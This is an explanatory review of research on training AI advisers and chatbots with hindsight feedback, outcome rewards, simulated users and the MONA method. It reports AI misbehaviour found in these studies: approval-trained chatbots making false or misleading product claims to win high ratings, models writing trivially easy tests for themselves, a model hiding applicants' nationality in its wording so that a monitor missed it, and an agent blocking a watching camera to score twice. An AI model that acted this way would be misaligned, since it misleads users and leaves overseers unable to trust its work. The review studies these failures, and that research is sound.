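Liang and colleagues compared immediate approval with hindsight feedback. In their experiments, a simulated customer needs a product with one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Each option has a price and eight features. The customer can't see the features, but the chatbot's instructions describe each one as present or absent or leave it unspecified. Liang and colleagues built similar settings for choosing a restaurant, with features such as the freshness of the fish, and an online course, with features such as whether it awards a certificate.

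Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the chatbots, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, bought a product or nothing from each, and then said which shop had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each chatbot model, used 10,000 for training, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further cases. Under immediate approval, the customer compared the shops right after the conversations. Under partial hindsight, the customer first found out whether the product it bought had the required feature. Under full hindsight, it also learned about the products it had not bought.

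The customer's utility follows a simple rule:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for a product without the required feature
- 1 for a product with the feature, if price doesn't matter
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if price does matter

In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two sets could do so, at $1,475 and $1,807. Buying the $1,475 set gives a utility of 1, and buying the $1,807 set gives 1,475 / 1,807, or 0.82. The shop also had a $953 set whose description didn't mention 3D. A chatbot trained on immediate approval said all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought the $953 set. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said it was unclear from the description whether the $953 set could play them, and recommended the $1,475 set.

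Liang and colleagues rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1, like utility. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on immediate approval, using a reward model and proximal policy optimisation, satisfaction reached 0.97 and utility fell to −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71% must have bought something unsuitable. Training with partial hindsight gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Full hindsight also improved utility and aligned satisfaction with it.

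A utility of 0.18 is far below what a perfect adviser would average, though even that would be only about 0.70 if the three kinds of description are equally common and an unspecified feature counts as missing. Under those assumptions, nothing in the shop is suitable in 8 of 27 cases, and the best advice is to buy nothing, which scores 0. Partial hindsight also fails to catch overpayment, as with the $950 dishwasher, whose buyer has a utility of 770 / 950, or 0.81.

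Direct preference optimisation gave a similar pattern. Under immediate approval, satisfaction was 0.95 and utility was −0.51, compared with 0.35 and 0.18 under partial hindsight. Utility fell significantly more under immediate approval with proximal policy optimisation. One likely reason is that this method keeps generating and scoring new answers, which gives the chatbot more chances to find claims that please customers. Hindsight also worked when the small chatbot model, rather than the 70-billion-parameter model, simulated the outcomes, although utility was a little lower, at 0.12.

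*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks more closely at the language that approval training produces in the same shopping setting. After training, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) all became more common. A check for false statements would therefore catch only some of the misleading replies.

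### Did hindsight help real customers?

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online, each of whom shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate approval, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

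| Measure | Trained on immediate approval | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the better one. Among people who used the approval-trained chatbot, first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. In the simulations, however, hindsight training greatly reduced immediate satisfaction. The simulated customers may have disliked bad news more than people do, although the simulation figures above come from a different model.

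The chatbots' replies in this study were written in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked the same questions read the same text. The approval-trained chatbot made things up in eight of the ten scenarios and the hindsight-trained one in none. The differences are large, but they come from ten scripts per chatbot, and the very small p-values that Liang and colleagues report describe variation among participants better than variation among conversations.

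A separate study checked whether the simulated customer judged shops as people do. For each of ten scenarios from the training data, 30 people chose between two shops, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement on shops is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still do so in all ten scenarios in about 6% of such studies.

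Training also affected results on tests unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up information in a text, Llama-3-8B was right on 57% of question-answering items before training, 50% after training on immediate approval, and 58% after training on partial hindsight. The corresponding scores were 58%, 51% and 60% for summaries, and 58%, 57% and 62% for dialogue. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was weak at this task even before training, and the changes were small. They suggest that training on immediate approval did some harm outside the shopping tasks and that training on partial hindsight avoided it.

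The chatbots were small and simulated customers provided all the training feedback, but the artificial choices are probably a bigger limitation. Each customer had one absolute requirement, and a table recorded whether each product met it. A real television might have the required resolution and still be too big for the room, and nobody could write such a table for a job offer. The human participants only read a message about a product they hadn't paid for and would never use.

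### Advisers rewarded by task success

Hindsight feedback still depends on a judge, who could be wrong about what they have seen. When the follower is a computer program and the result of its task can be checked, the reward can come directly from that result. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a method called CADDIE. The follower is an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching for a document, and reading what comes back. A second language model reads the record of the agent's work so far and gives it advice. Training changes only the adviser.

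Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent starts a task and works up to a randomly chosen step, such as the sixth search.
2. The adviser writes 16 different pieces of advice for that situation.
3. The agent continues from the same situation once for each piece of advice, until it finishes or runs out of its allowance.
4. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the advice behind the successful attempts more likely.

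Each piece of advice gets a reward of 1 if the attempt using it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advice behind each success gets 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the rewards don't show which advice was better, and training discards the group.

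A single attempt is a noisy test of advice. Suppose one suggestion gives the agent a 60% chance of success and another gives it 30%. With one attempt each, there is a 42% chance that only the better suggestion succeeds, a 12% chance that only the worse one does, and a 46% chance that they tie. Over thousands of groups, the better kind of advice still scores higher on average. Polezhaev and colleagues tried averaging five attempts per suggestion, but the final results were similar, so they used one attempt in the main experiments to save computation.

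The adviser and the agent were both versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The agent answered questions that required combining several facts, and did household chores in a text-based simulation. For the questions, it searched either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia. At test time, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times.

| Adviser | Questions, supplied passages | Questions, Wikipedia | Household chores |
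|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained as an adviser | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, untrained as an adviser | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with CADDIE | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The trained small model's advice worked better than Kimi K3's in all three settings, by a wide margin in two, even though Kimi K3 is a far more capable model. Someone comparing the two advisers' comments might well have preferred Kimi K3's. With the supplied passages, Kimi K3's advice lowered its own success rate from 38.6% to 30.2%, while advice from the small model, which had never worked with Kimi K3 during training, raised it to 51.0%.

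Without further training, advisers trained on these questions often helped with other tasks. One raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a larger agent, from 50.3% to 58.1% in simulated customer service for a shop. But another reduced the same agent's success rate on difficult web searches from 48.8% to 44.5%. The best advice depended on the agent. In these searches, the 4-billion-parameter agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions about what to look for. The larger agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from advice to stop and answer. Polezhaev and colleagues present this pattern as descriptive because the agents chose when to ask for help.

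### Advisor Models

An earlier method, Advisor Models, uses the same kind of reward but usually gives the advice before the task begins or after a first attempt. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed it in *How to Train Your Advisor* for commercial models that customers can use but not retrain. A small model reads each request and writes advice for the commercial model, and is trained using the score of the final answer as its reward.

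In a small test on 25 US tax returns from the easiest level of a benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right without help. Its score fell to 52.0% when an untrained adviser saw its first attempt and suggested revisions, but rose to 76.8% after the adviser was trained. The trained adviser also raised the newer GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the adviser had trained only with GPT-4.1 mini.

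Asawa and colleagues also trained an adviser to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, fix software faults in fewer steps. On its own, the model fixed 61.2% of the faults and took 19.1 steps on average. With an untrained adviser, it took only 13.7 steps but fixed only 52.6%. With the trained adviser, it took 14.4 steps and again fixed 61.2%. The reward depended on both speed and success, so advice received little reward if it saved steps by leading the model to give up on a fault.

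Training also made the advisers' text more usable. In one example, vague, general advice became clear and specific. The training didn't reward specificity directly, but specific advice led to higher scores. Outcome rewards therefore seem able to teach an adviser what information its follower needs. They can't supply knowledge that neither model has or can find by trial and error. When Asawa and colleagues trained an adviser on competition mathematics, where the adviser had no more knowledge than the follower, the training made no significant difference.

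### When the follower is a person

CADDIE depends on restoring the same situation 16 times. A person who has tried one set of instructions for wiring a light switch can't forget them before trying another. Researchers would have to give different instructions to different people, some of whom have wired a switch before. Suppose that half of all readers succeed about 90% of the time and half about 10%, almost regardless of which instructions they read. If researchers could retest the same person with no memory of earlier attempts, each result would have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With randomly chosen people, half of whom succeed overall, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so detecting the same small improvement takes almost three times as many attempts.

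Polezhaev and colleagues trained their question-answering advisers for 2,000 updates with a batch size of 128, which means at least roughly 250,000 attempts. Each failed attempt used some computing time, but if a model were trained on the results of people following electrical instructions, some failures would injure them.

People also misread advice, skip steps and stop halfway. An outcome reward penalises the advice for these failures, which helps if the follower in training resembles the eventual reader. For example, instructions that fail because beginners confuse two screws should get a low reward. Using an AI agent or simulated user as a substitute is risky, because a language model reads every line and doesn't have to do physical work while reading. Training with one might therefore favour long, dense instructions that a person would abandon. CADDIE's advisers mostly transferred between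 agents, but all of those agents were language models, and even among them the most useful advice varied.

The source of the reward matters too. In the experiments with CADDIE, a program or an independent judge decided whether the agent had succeeded, and the adviser could influence that decision only through the agent's work. For most advice to people, the only evidence of success is what the person reports, and the booking chatbots learned to tell people that they had succeeded.

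An adviser can also score well without guiding anyone through the task. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on tasks simple enough to solve in one go, the adviser can learn to write out the whole solution for the agent to copy. For the light switch, "call an electrician" would probably earn a higher success rate than any set of instructions. That is good advice for some people, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to learn to do the job or can't afford an electrician. If the reward depended only on whether the light comes on, it would still be the highest-scoring answer for everyone.

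## Training experiments on conversations of many steps

Someone replaces the light switch in their hall, and afterwards the light works only some of the time. They ask a chatbot what is wrong. It could list common causes, such as a loose wire or a faulty bulb, or it could ask whether another switch controls the same light. If there is one at the top of the stairs, the most likely fault is a wire on the wrong terminal. The chatbot can then explain, in four more replies, how to turn off the power and test the wires, which terminal to look at, which wires to swap, and how to check the light from both switches.

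The opening question determines the result, but it gives the user no information. A rater who sees only the two first replies may well prefer the list, and training then makes the list more likely. The same thing can happen at every later turn. After the list, the best-rated second reply might explain clearly how to tighten a loose wire, and the best-rated third might recommend a good brand of bulb. Raters would prefer each reply to the alternatives at that point, but the light would still not work properly.

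Waiting for the final result to give a reward also creates what researchers call the credit assignment problem. If the light works after five replies, the reward doesn't show which of them helped, so a friendly closing message gets as much credit as the question about the second switch. Over enough conversations, the question gets more credit on average, but differences between users can make the number of conversations needed very large.

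### Comparing finished conversations

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data causes models to guess so often at what an ambiguous request means. They propose comparing responses one exchange later. A simulated user answers the model's question, the model gives its final answer, and the label depends on whether the user wanted that answer.

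They tested this on short factual questions, many of which had several accepted answers because people interpreted them differently. Each accepted answer became a simulated user. If a question has four accepted answers, a direct answer can satisfy only one of the four users, so a clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them wins the comparison. The direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved by 4–5% over standard labelling on F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The gain is modest, and the setting was easy because the simulated users knew exactly what they meant. Real users may not know their options, as with the person in the hall, who may not know that two-way switches exist.

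Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use conversation-level preferences, which compare two whole conversations. In their formal setting, x_h is everything the speakers have said before the model's reply at turn h, and y_h is that reply. The other speaker's response then completes the next state, x_(h+1). After H turns, a judge compares the final transcripts of two conversations that began from the same context, such as the topic of a lesson. There is no feedback before that. Training looks for the policy π (a way of choosing replies) that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

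maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Unlike the Bradley–Terry formula, this approach doesn't assume that every conversation has a score. If judges preferred a patient lesson to a lively one, a lively one to a thorough one, and a thorough one to a patient one, no set of scores could reproduce their choices. Even then, no other policy would beat a certain mixture of the three more than half the time.

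To pass the verdict back to a single turn, the algorithm estimates a value for each possible reply:

Q(x_h, y_h) = average of [P(finished conversation beats the model's own conversations) − α × drift from turn h onward]

The average covers the ways the conversation could continue after that reply, and α sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The model's own conversations, which serve as the opponent, start from the beginning and not from turn h. A reply in a bad conversation therefore has a low value even if it is the best way to continue.

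Suppose the chatbot opens with the question about the second switch 20% of the time and with the list 80% of the time, and that conversations opening with the question beat those opening with the list 75% of the time. Against the chatbot's own mixture of openings, the question's value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70, and the list's is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45. Without the drift penalty, each update multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(η × difference in value), where η (eta) is the step size. With η = 1, the question's share rises to 24% after one update and 75% after ten, although nobody has rated the question itself.

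Shani and colleagues tested the method with a simulation called Education Dialogue, in which one small language model plays a teacher and another plays a student. The student might learn best through discussion, lectures or hands-on activities, and the teacher has to find out which. In one sample lesson on the periodic table, the teacher keeps lecturing a student who has asked for a discussion, and the student gives up. In another, the teacher agrees to try a discussion and the student follows the explanation. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences, using criteria such as whether the explanations were clear and whether the student felt free to ask questions.

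The researchers compared training on whole conversations with two kinds of single-turn training. In the first, the judge compared two possible replies at the same turn and was told to consider their effect on the whole lesson. In the second, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply and the judge compared the endings. With a reward model, the second kind did no better than the first, winning 48.5% of lessons against it. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates based on continued lessons go out of date as the teacher changes during training. Training on whole conversations won about 60% of lessons against both kinds when it used a reward model, and about 64% when it used the preferences directly. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher and Gemini Ultra as the judge, the corresponding win rates against the first kind were 82% and more than 90%.

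These are large differences, but the judge in the last comparison was also the model whose preferences the training targeted. Its criteria explicitly concerned things other than whether the student understood the topic, and nobody tested the student. The experiment is good evidence that training can use a verdict on a whole conversation to improve the individual turns, but that verdict was still a form of immediate approval, given at the end of the lesson.

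### CollabLLM

Another way to give a single reply its due is to simulate what happens next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, define the reward for a reply m as the expected score of the conversation it leads to:

reward(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation), given the user's goal g

The simulated user receives the goal, which the assistant doesn't see, and instructions to behave like a typical user. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues look only a few turns ahead, and found two turns a good compromise. The score has three parts:

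R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference, such as the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The second part is a penalty for the tokens (words or parts of words) the user has to read and write. The penalty per token is λ (lambda), and the total penalty is at most 1. An AI judge scores interactivity between 0 and 1. If a conversation succeeds, has a penalty of 0.3 and scores 0.8 for interactivity, R is 1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5. If it fails, has a penalty of 0.4 and scores 0.7, R is 0 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3. If three of a reply's four continuations have an R of 1.5 and the other has an R of 0.3, the reply's score is the average, 1.2.

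The formula can also rank a failure above a success. A short, lively conversation that doesn't solve the problem could score 0 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.9, while a long, dull one that does scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. For electrical work, the weight on success would have to be much higher.

One case from the paper shows how judging each reply separately can lead to the mistake described at the start of this section. A simulated user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The first candidate reply was a complete program that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The second asked about the user's requirements. An AI judge of helpfulness rated the first higher. Both scored zero on immediate task success, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply didn't include one. When the reward was calculated by looking two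 or three turns ahead, the second reply scored much higher, and its conversation ended with a program that passed every test. After the first reply, the user pointed out the unwanted steps, but the final program was still wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three simulated tasks and compared it with the untrained model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. The figures below are for the version trained with direct preference optimisation on freshly simulated conversations.

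| Task and measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: overlap with the target article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained model also wrote 18–30% fewer tokens per conversation than the untrained one. Its interactivity score on the writing task rose from 46 to 92, but training had rewarded interactivity directly, so the gains in task success are more informative. Those gains were small, and the model still failed most of the programming and mathematics problems.

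CollabLLM's tendency to ask questions carried over to a reading comprehension test, where some of its questions were unnecessary. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Unnecessary questions would annoy a user who has already given the relevant details, such as that there is a second switch.

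In a trial with 201 people, each participant wrote a blog post, a story or other creative piece, or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. Some complained that the untrained model agreed with nearly everything they wrote. One said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given. The participants rated their own documents straight afterwards, so the trial doesn't show whether a personal statement would have impressed its intended readers.

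### Dividing the final result among the turns

Simulating several futures for every reply is expensive, and so is paying people to label each turn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, instead infer step-level rewards, one for each turn, from the final result alone. They train a second language model as a scorer. Its score for the reply y_k at turn k uses the same ratio as direct preference optimisation:

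score(k) = β × log(scorer(y_k) / start(y_k))

Here scorer(y_k) and start(y_k) are the probabilities that the scorer and a fixed starting model give to the reply. Training adjusts the scorer so that the sum of the scores over a conversation predicts whether the conversation succeeded. Replies that are common in successes and rare in failures come to have high scores, and those equally common in both stay near zero. The method then divides the final result R among the turns:

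reward(k) = R × exp(score(k) / η) / sum over all turns j of exp(score(j) / η)

In this formula, η controls how evenly the reward is spread across the replies. Suppose the conversation about the hall light succeeds, so R = 1, and the five replies have scores of 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With η = 1, the opening question receives 55% of the reward, each of the next three replies 12%, and the closing message 7%. With a very small η, almost all the reward would go to the opening question, and with a very large η, each reply would receive about a fifth.

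Wang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on three tasks with simulated users. Under one of the training algorithms they tried, dividing the reward in this way raised accuracy in mathematics tutoring from 29.1%, when every turn received the full reward, to 32.5%. It also raised the share of correct medical diagnoses from 65.1% to 69.2%. Random division reached 30.0% in mathematics, so some of the gain there may have come from splitting the reward at all, but in the medical task random division did worse than the undivided reward.

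The researchers also asked three human experts to agree on the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The inferred scores matched the experts' choice in 48 of 64 cases, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. In one tutoring conversation, the scorer learned within 20 updates to rank an early clarifying reply highest, and still did at the end of training. This is the result one would hope for in the hall light example. But the tutoring task counted as a success if the tutor reached the right answer after the student had revealed the whole problem, whether or not the student learned anything.

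### How well simulated users stand in for people

CollabLLM and the turn-level method both train with simulated users, but replies that work on simulated users may not work on people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulator used. Three of the simulators were ordinary language models instructed to act as users. The fourth was a model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. AI judges that could see the user's goal scored each finished conversation.

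| Simulator used in training | Wins over the untrained assistant on real users' requests, AI judges | Wins over the untrained assistant, human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with varied personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The 283 participants worked on writing tasks similar to those in the CollabLLM trial, but saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one at each turn. They had no detectable preference for the assistant trained with basic role-play over the untrained one. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both.

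The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator may have done better because it learned to deal with awkward users. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, whose messages were vaguer and left out more information. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one. A larger fine-tuned simulator also produced a better assistant, while a larger role-playing one made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role-playing and editing, and had no significant effect on mathematics and programming.

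This makes the CollabLLM trial harder to interpret, because its simulator was also a role-playing model, yet its assistant did help people. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, and CollabLLM's reward included a reference solution and a penalty for length. Perhaps a reward tied to the task makes up for an unrealistic simulated user, but no experiment has tested that.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators, in which models play the user, with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than people, showed less frustration and gave more positive feedback. Because they were so cooperative and showed so little frustration, AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate in simulated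 shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. An assistant trained on such customers might serve those speakers worse, although the study used simulated customers only to evaluate agents, not to train them.

For guidance, the most damaging fault of simulated users may be that they reveal too much at the start. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, broke users' goals into separate pieces of information. Real users gave 56% of these in their first message, while the role-playing models examined gave 70–77%. If the simulated owner of the hall light always mentions the second switch at once, the assistant gets no practice in asking about it.

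Simulators fine-tuned on real messages have the opposite weakness. They wander off or end the conversation before stating what they need. Gul and colleagues trained a simulator to cover the user's goal and to avoid being flagged by a detector of simulated users. On their combined test of realism and staying on task, 46.2% of its conversations were usable, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol playing a user, and 80.2% for real conversations. The new simulator's figure fell to 12.6% when the goal had seven parts, as a home repair easily could.

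The detector needed regular retraining. When Gul and colleagues kept it fixed, the simulator, which is meant to help train the assistant, hacked its reward by learning a narrow range of message lengths that fooled the detector. Only 11% of conversations then passed the final tests of naturalness, compared with 42% when there was no reward for naturalness.

A simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write down a private reaction to each reply and a rating from 1 to 5 before responding. Assistants trained on these ratings did about as well as assistants trained with separate AI judges, using less than half the computation. Users often keep such reactions to themselves, and 85% of their turns in the training data contained neither criticism nor praise. But Naous and colleagues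 limited the private reactions to things a user could notice at the time. This makes the simulation more realistic, but it makes the reward less useful for guidance, because a beginner wouldn't notice that the instructions left out a voltage test.

### MONA

Training that gives early replies credit for later results also lets a model learn schemes that take several turns. Early in the conversation about the hall light, a chatbot could remark that lights in older houses are often unreliable. If the user then accepts a light that still fails and rates the conversation highly, training rewards the remark. A judge might see nothing wrong with any single reply.

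MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the reward for such schemes. Ordinary training over several steps chooses an action a in situation s to maximise

immediate reward(s, a) + expected rewards at all later steps

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

immediate reward(s, a) + overseer's forecast of how useful a will be

Under MONA, the remark about older houses would earn credit only if the overseer expected it to help fix the light. The question about the second switch would earn credit if the overseer knew why it mattered. An electrician would know, but the raters who preferred the list might not. MONA therefore doesn't solve the problem of undervalued questions unless the overseer has the right expertise.

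*MONA* describes three experiments that compare the two kinds of training using the same rewards at each step. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs passed them but failed a better, independent set. With MONA, the model passed fewer of its own tests but did better on the independent set, because the reward for passing the tests no longer reinforced writing easy ones.

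In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For one Welsh applicant, it praised a low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned that the same finances left very little to spare. The monitor, another language model, almost never objected. The MONA-trained model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

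In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Blocking the camera let it push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the published results for a neural-network agent and found that ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9%. The training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the agent had probably not learned enough, and an agent that does very little can easily avoid cheating.

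MONA limits performance by design, because a model can't learn a good plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer. The researchers' example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first thought was a blunder. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still find and correct most reward hacking. MONA also doesn't address faults within a single step. A flattering reply can win the overseer's approval immediately, and a ten-step set of instructions in one message counts as one step.

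MONA disagrees with CollabLLM about where foresight should come from. CollabLLM rewards a reply for what happens in simulated continuations, whether or not a person would have predicted it. MONA ranks forecasts made by letting the AI finish the task in a simulator among the least safe kinds, because they restore most of the incentive for multi-step schemes. A forecast of roughly this kind brought back the hidden use of nationality in the loan task. MONA might lose little on the hall light with a good electrician as overseer, since electricians already ask the useful questions. Experienced advisers disagree about which questions matter for the job offer, so an overseer's forecast there could rule out good advice as easily as bad.

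## Experiments with other ways of collecting feedback

Suppose a chatbot writes two sets of instructions for replacing a light switch. Set A has a good plan: photograph the wiring, label the wires, move them to the new switch one at a time, and check the light before screwing everything back. But its second step tells the reader to cut the power by turning the light off, which leaves a live wire behind the plate. Set B correctly says to turn off the breaker and test the wires, but then adds little more than "swap the old switch for the new one". Many judges would prefer A. Some wouldn't notice the mistake in the second step, and others would decide that the rest of the plan made up for it.

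The label "A is better than B" is the same in both cases. Training on this pair makes all of A more likely, including both the dangerous step and the photographs. Other pairs can correct this, but it may take many. If a dangerous step reduces an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, researchers would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A judge could show them the problem immediately by underlining the step.

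Researchers can learn more by asking users to rate advice again after they act on it, scoring answers with expert rubrics, or grading them against written principles. They have also tried marking answers in more detail and using users' follow-up messages, human advice, and simulated reactions from other people the advice would affect.

### Marking parts of an answer

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that one answer is rarely better than another in every respect. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to questions about a document, such as a restaurant review or a news story. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as the passage being factually wrong or offering too many options at once. On average they marked 4.7 disliked passages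 and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from the start of the answer to the end. Each new version became the preferred answer in a training pair with the previous version. With set A, one pair would differ only in how the reader cuts the power. Both versions contain the good plan, so it has little effect on that pair.

Human judges compared the resulting models on 40 new questions. The scores below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

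| Training pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two answers, ranked by an annotator | 1465 |
| An answer and its first rewrite | 1525 |
| An answer and its final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons means winning about 73% of the time, though the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Using every intermediate version was not significantly better than using only the first and last. The score was still 1620 when the researchers cut the stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277, as many as the other methods had, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the advantage.

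Paid annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare two answers, only slightly longer than the 419 seconds they took to compare them without marking, because most of the work is careful reading. With marking, each pair of answers gave about 10 training pairs instead of one.

Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on the exact passages to mark. They had not been told to mark every problem, so an unmarked passage may still be bad. If every annotator overlooks a dangerous step, such as touching a live wire, it stays in both versions of every pair and training has roughly no effect on it. That is still better than an ordinary comparison, which reinforces the dangerous step whenever the answer containing it wins.

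A bigger worry is that the rewrite counts as better without anyone checking it. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate versions may be inconsistent. For example, the second step might now mention the breaker while the last step is still to restore the power at the switch. Their list of reasons for disliking a passage also doesn't include danger, and they say feedback on advice would need a different list. The gain was in judges' preferences, and none of the judges had to act on an answer.

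### What users say next

Someone who follows the instructions may write back to say what happened. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, estimate such reactions without waiting for them. They wrote positive and negative follow-up messages, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!", and used a language model to calculate how likely each would be after a given reply:

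score = average log P(positive messages) − average log P(negative messages)

If the averages are −14 and −17, the score is 3. There were 10 messages of each kind for each of three qualities: being understandable, being engaging and following instructions.

When Llama-3-8B supplied the probabilities, this score picked the preferred answer in an average of 66.4% of pairs across eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 written comments about answers raised this to 71.0%. The best conventional reward model, trained on about a million labelled pairs, reached 76.3%. Zhang and colleagues then had Llama write several answers to each prompt and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Llama's win rate against a version of GPT-4, as judged by another GPT-4 model, rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. The same procedure lowered Qwen2-7B's win rate on this test from 29.7% to 28.8%, but the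 model improved slightly on two other tests. When the scorer had been fine-tuned on the comments, Qwen2-7B's win rate rose to 34.3%.

This places no burden on users because none take part, but the reward depends on an assistant model's idea of a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), assistant models were poor at simulating users, and better assistants were worse at it. The prepared messages also express immediate approval, and a user is likely to answer set A with "That makes perfect sense!" before opening the wall.

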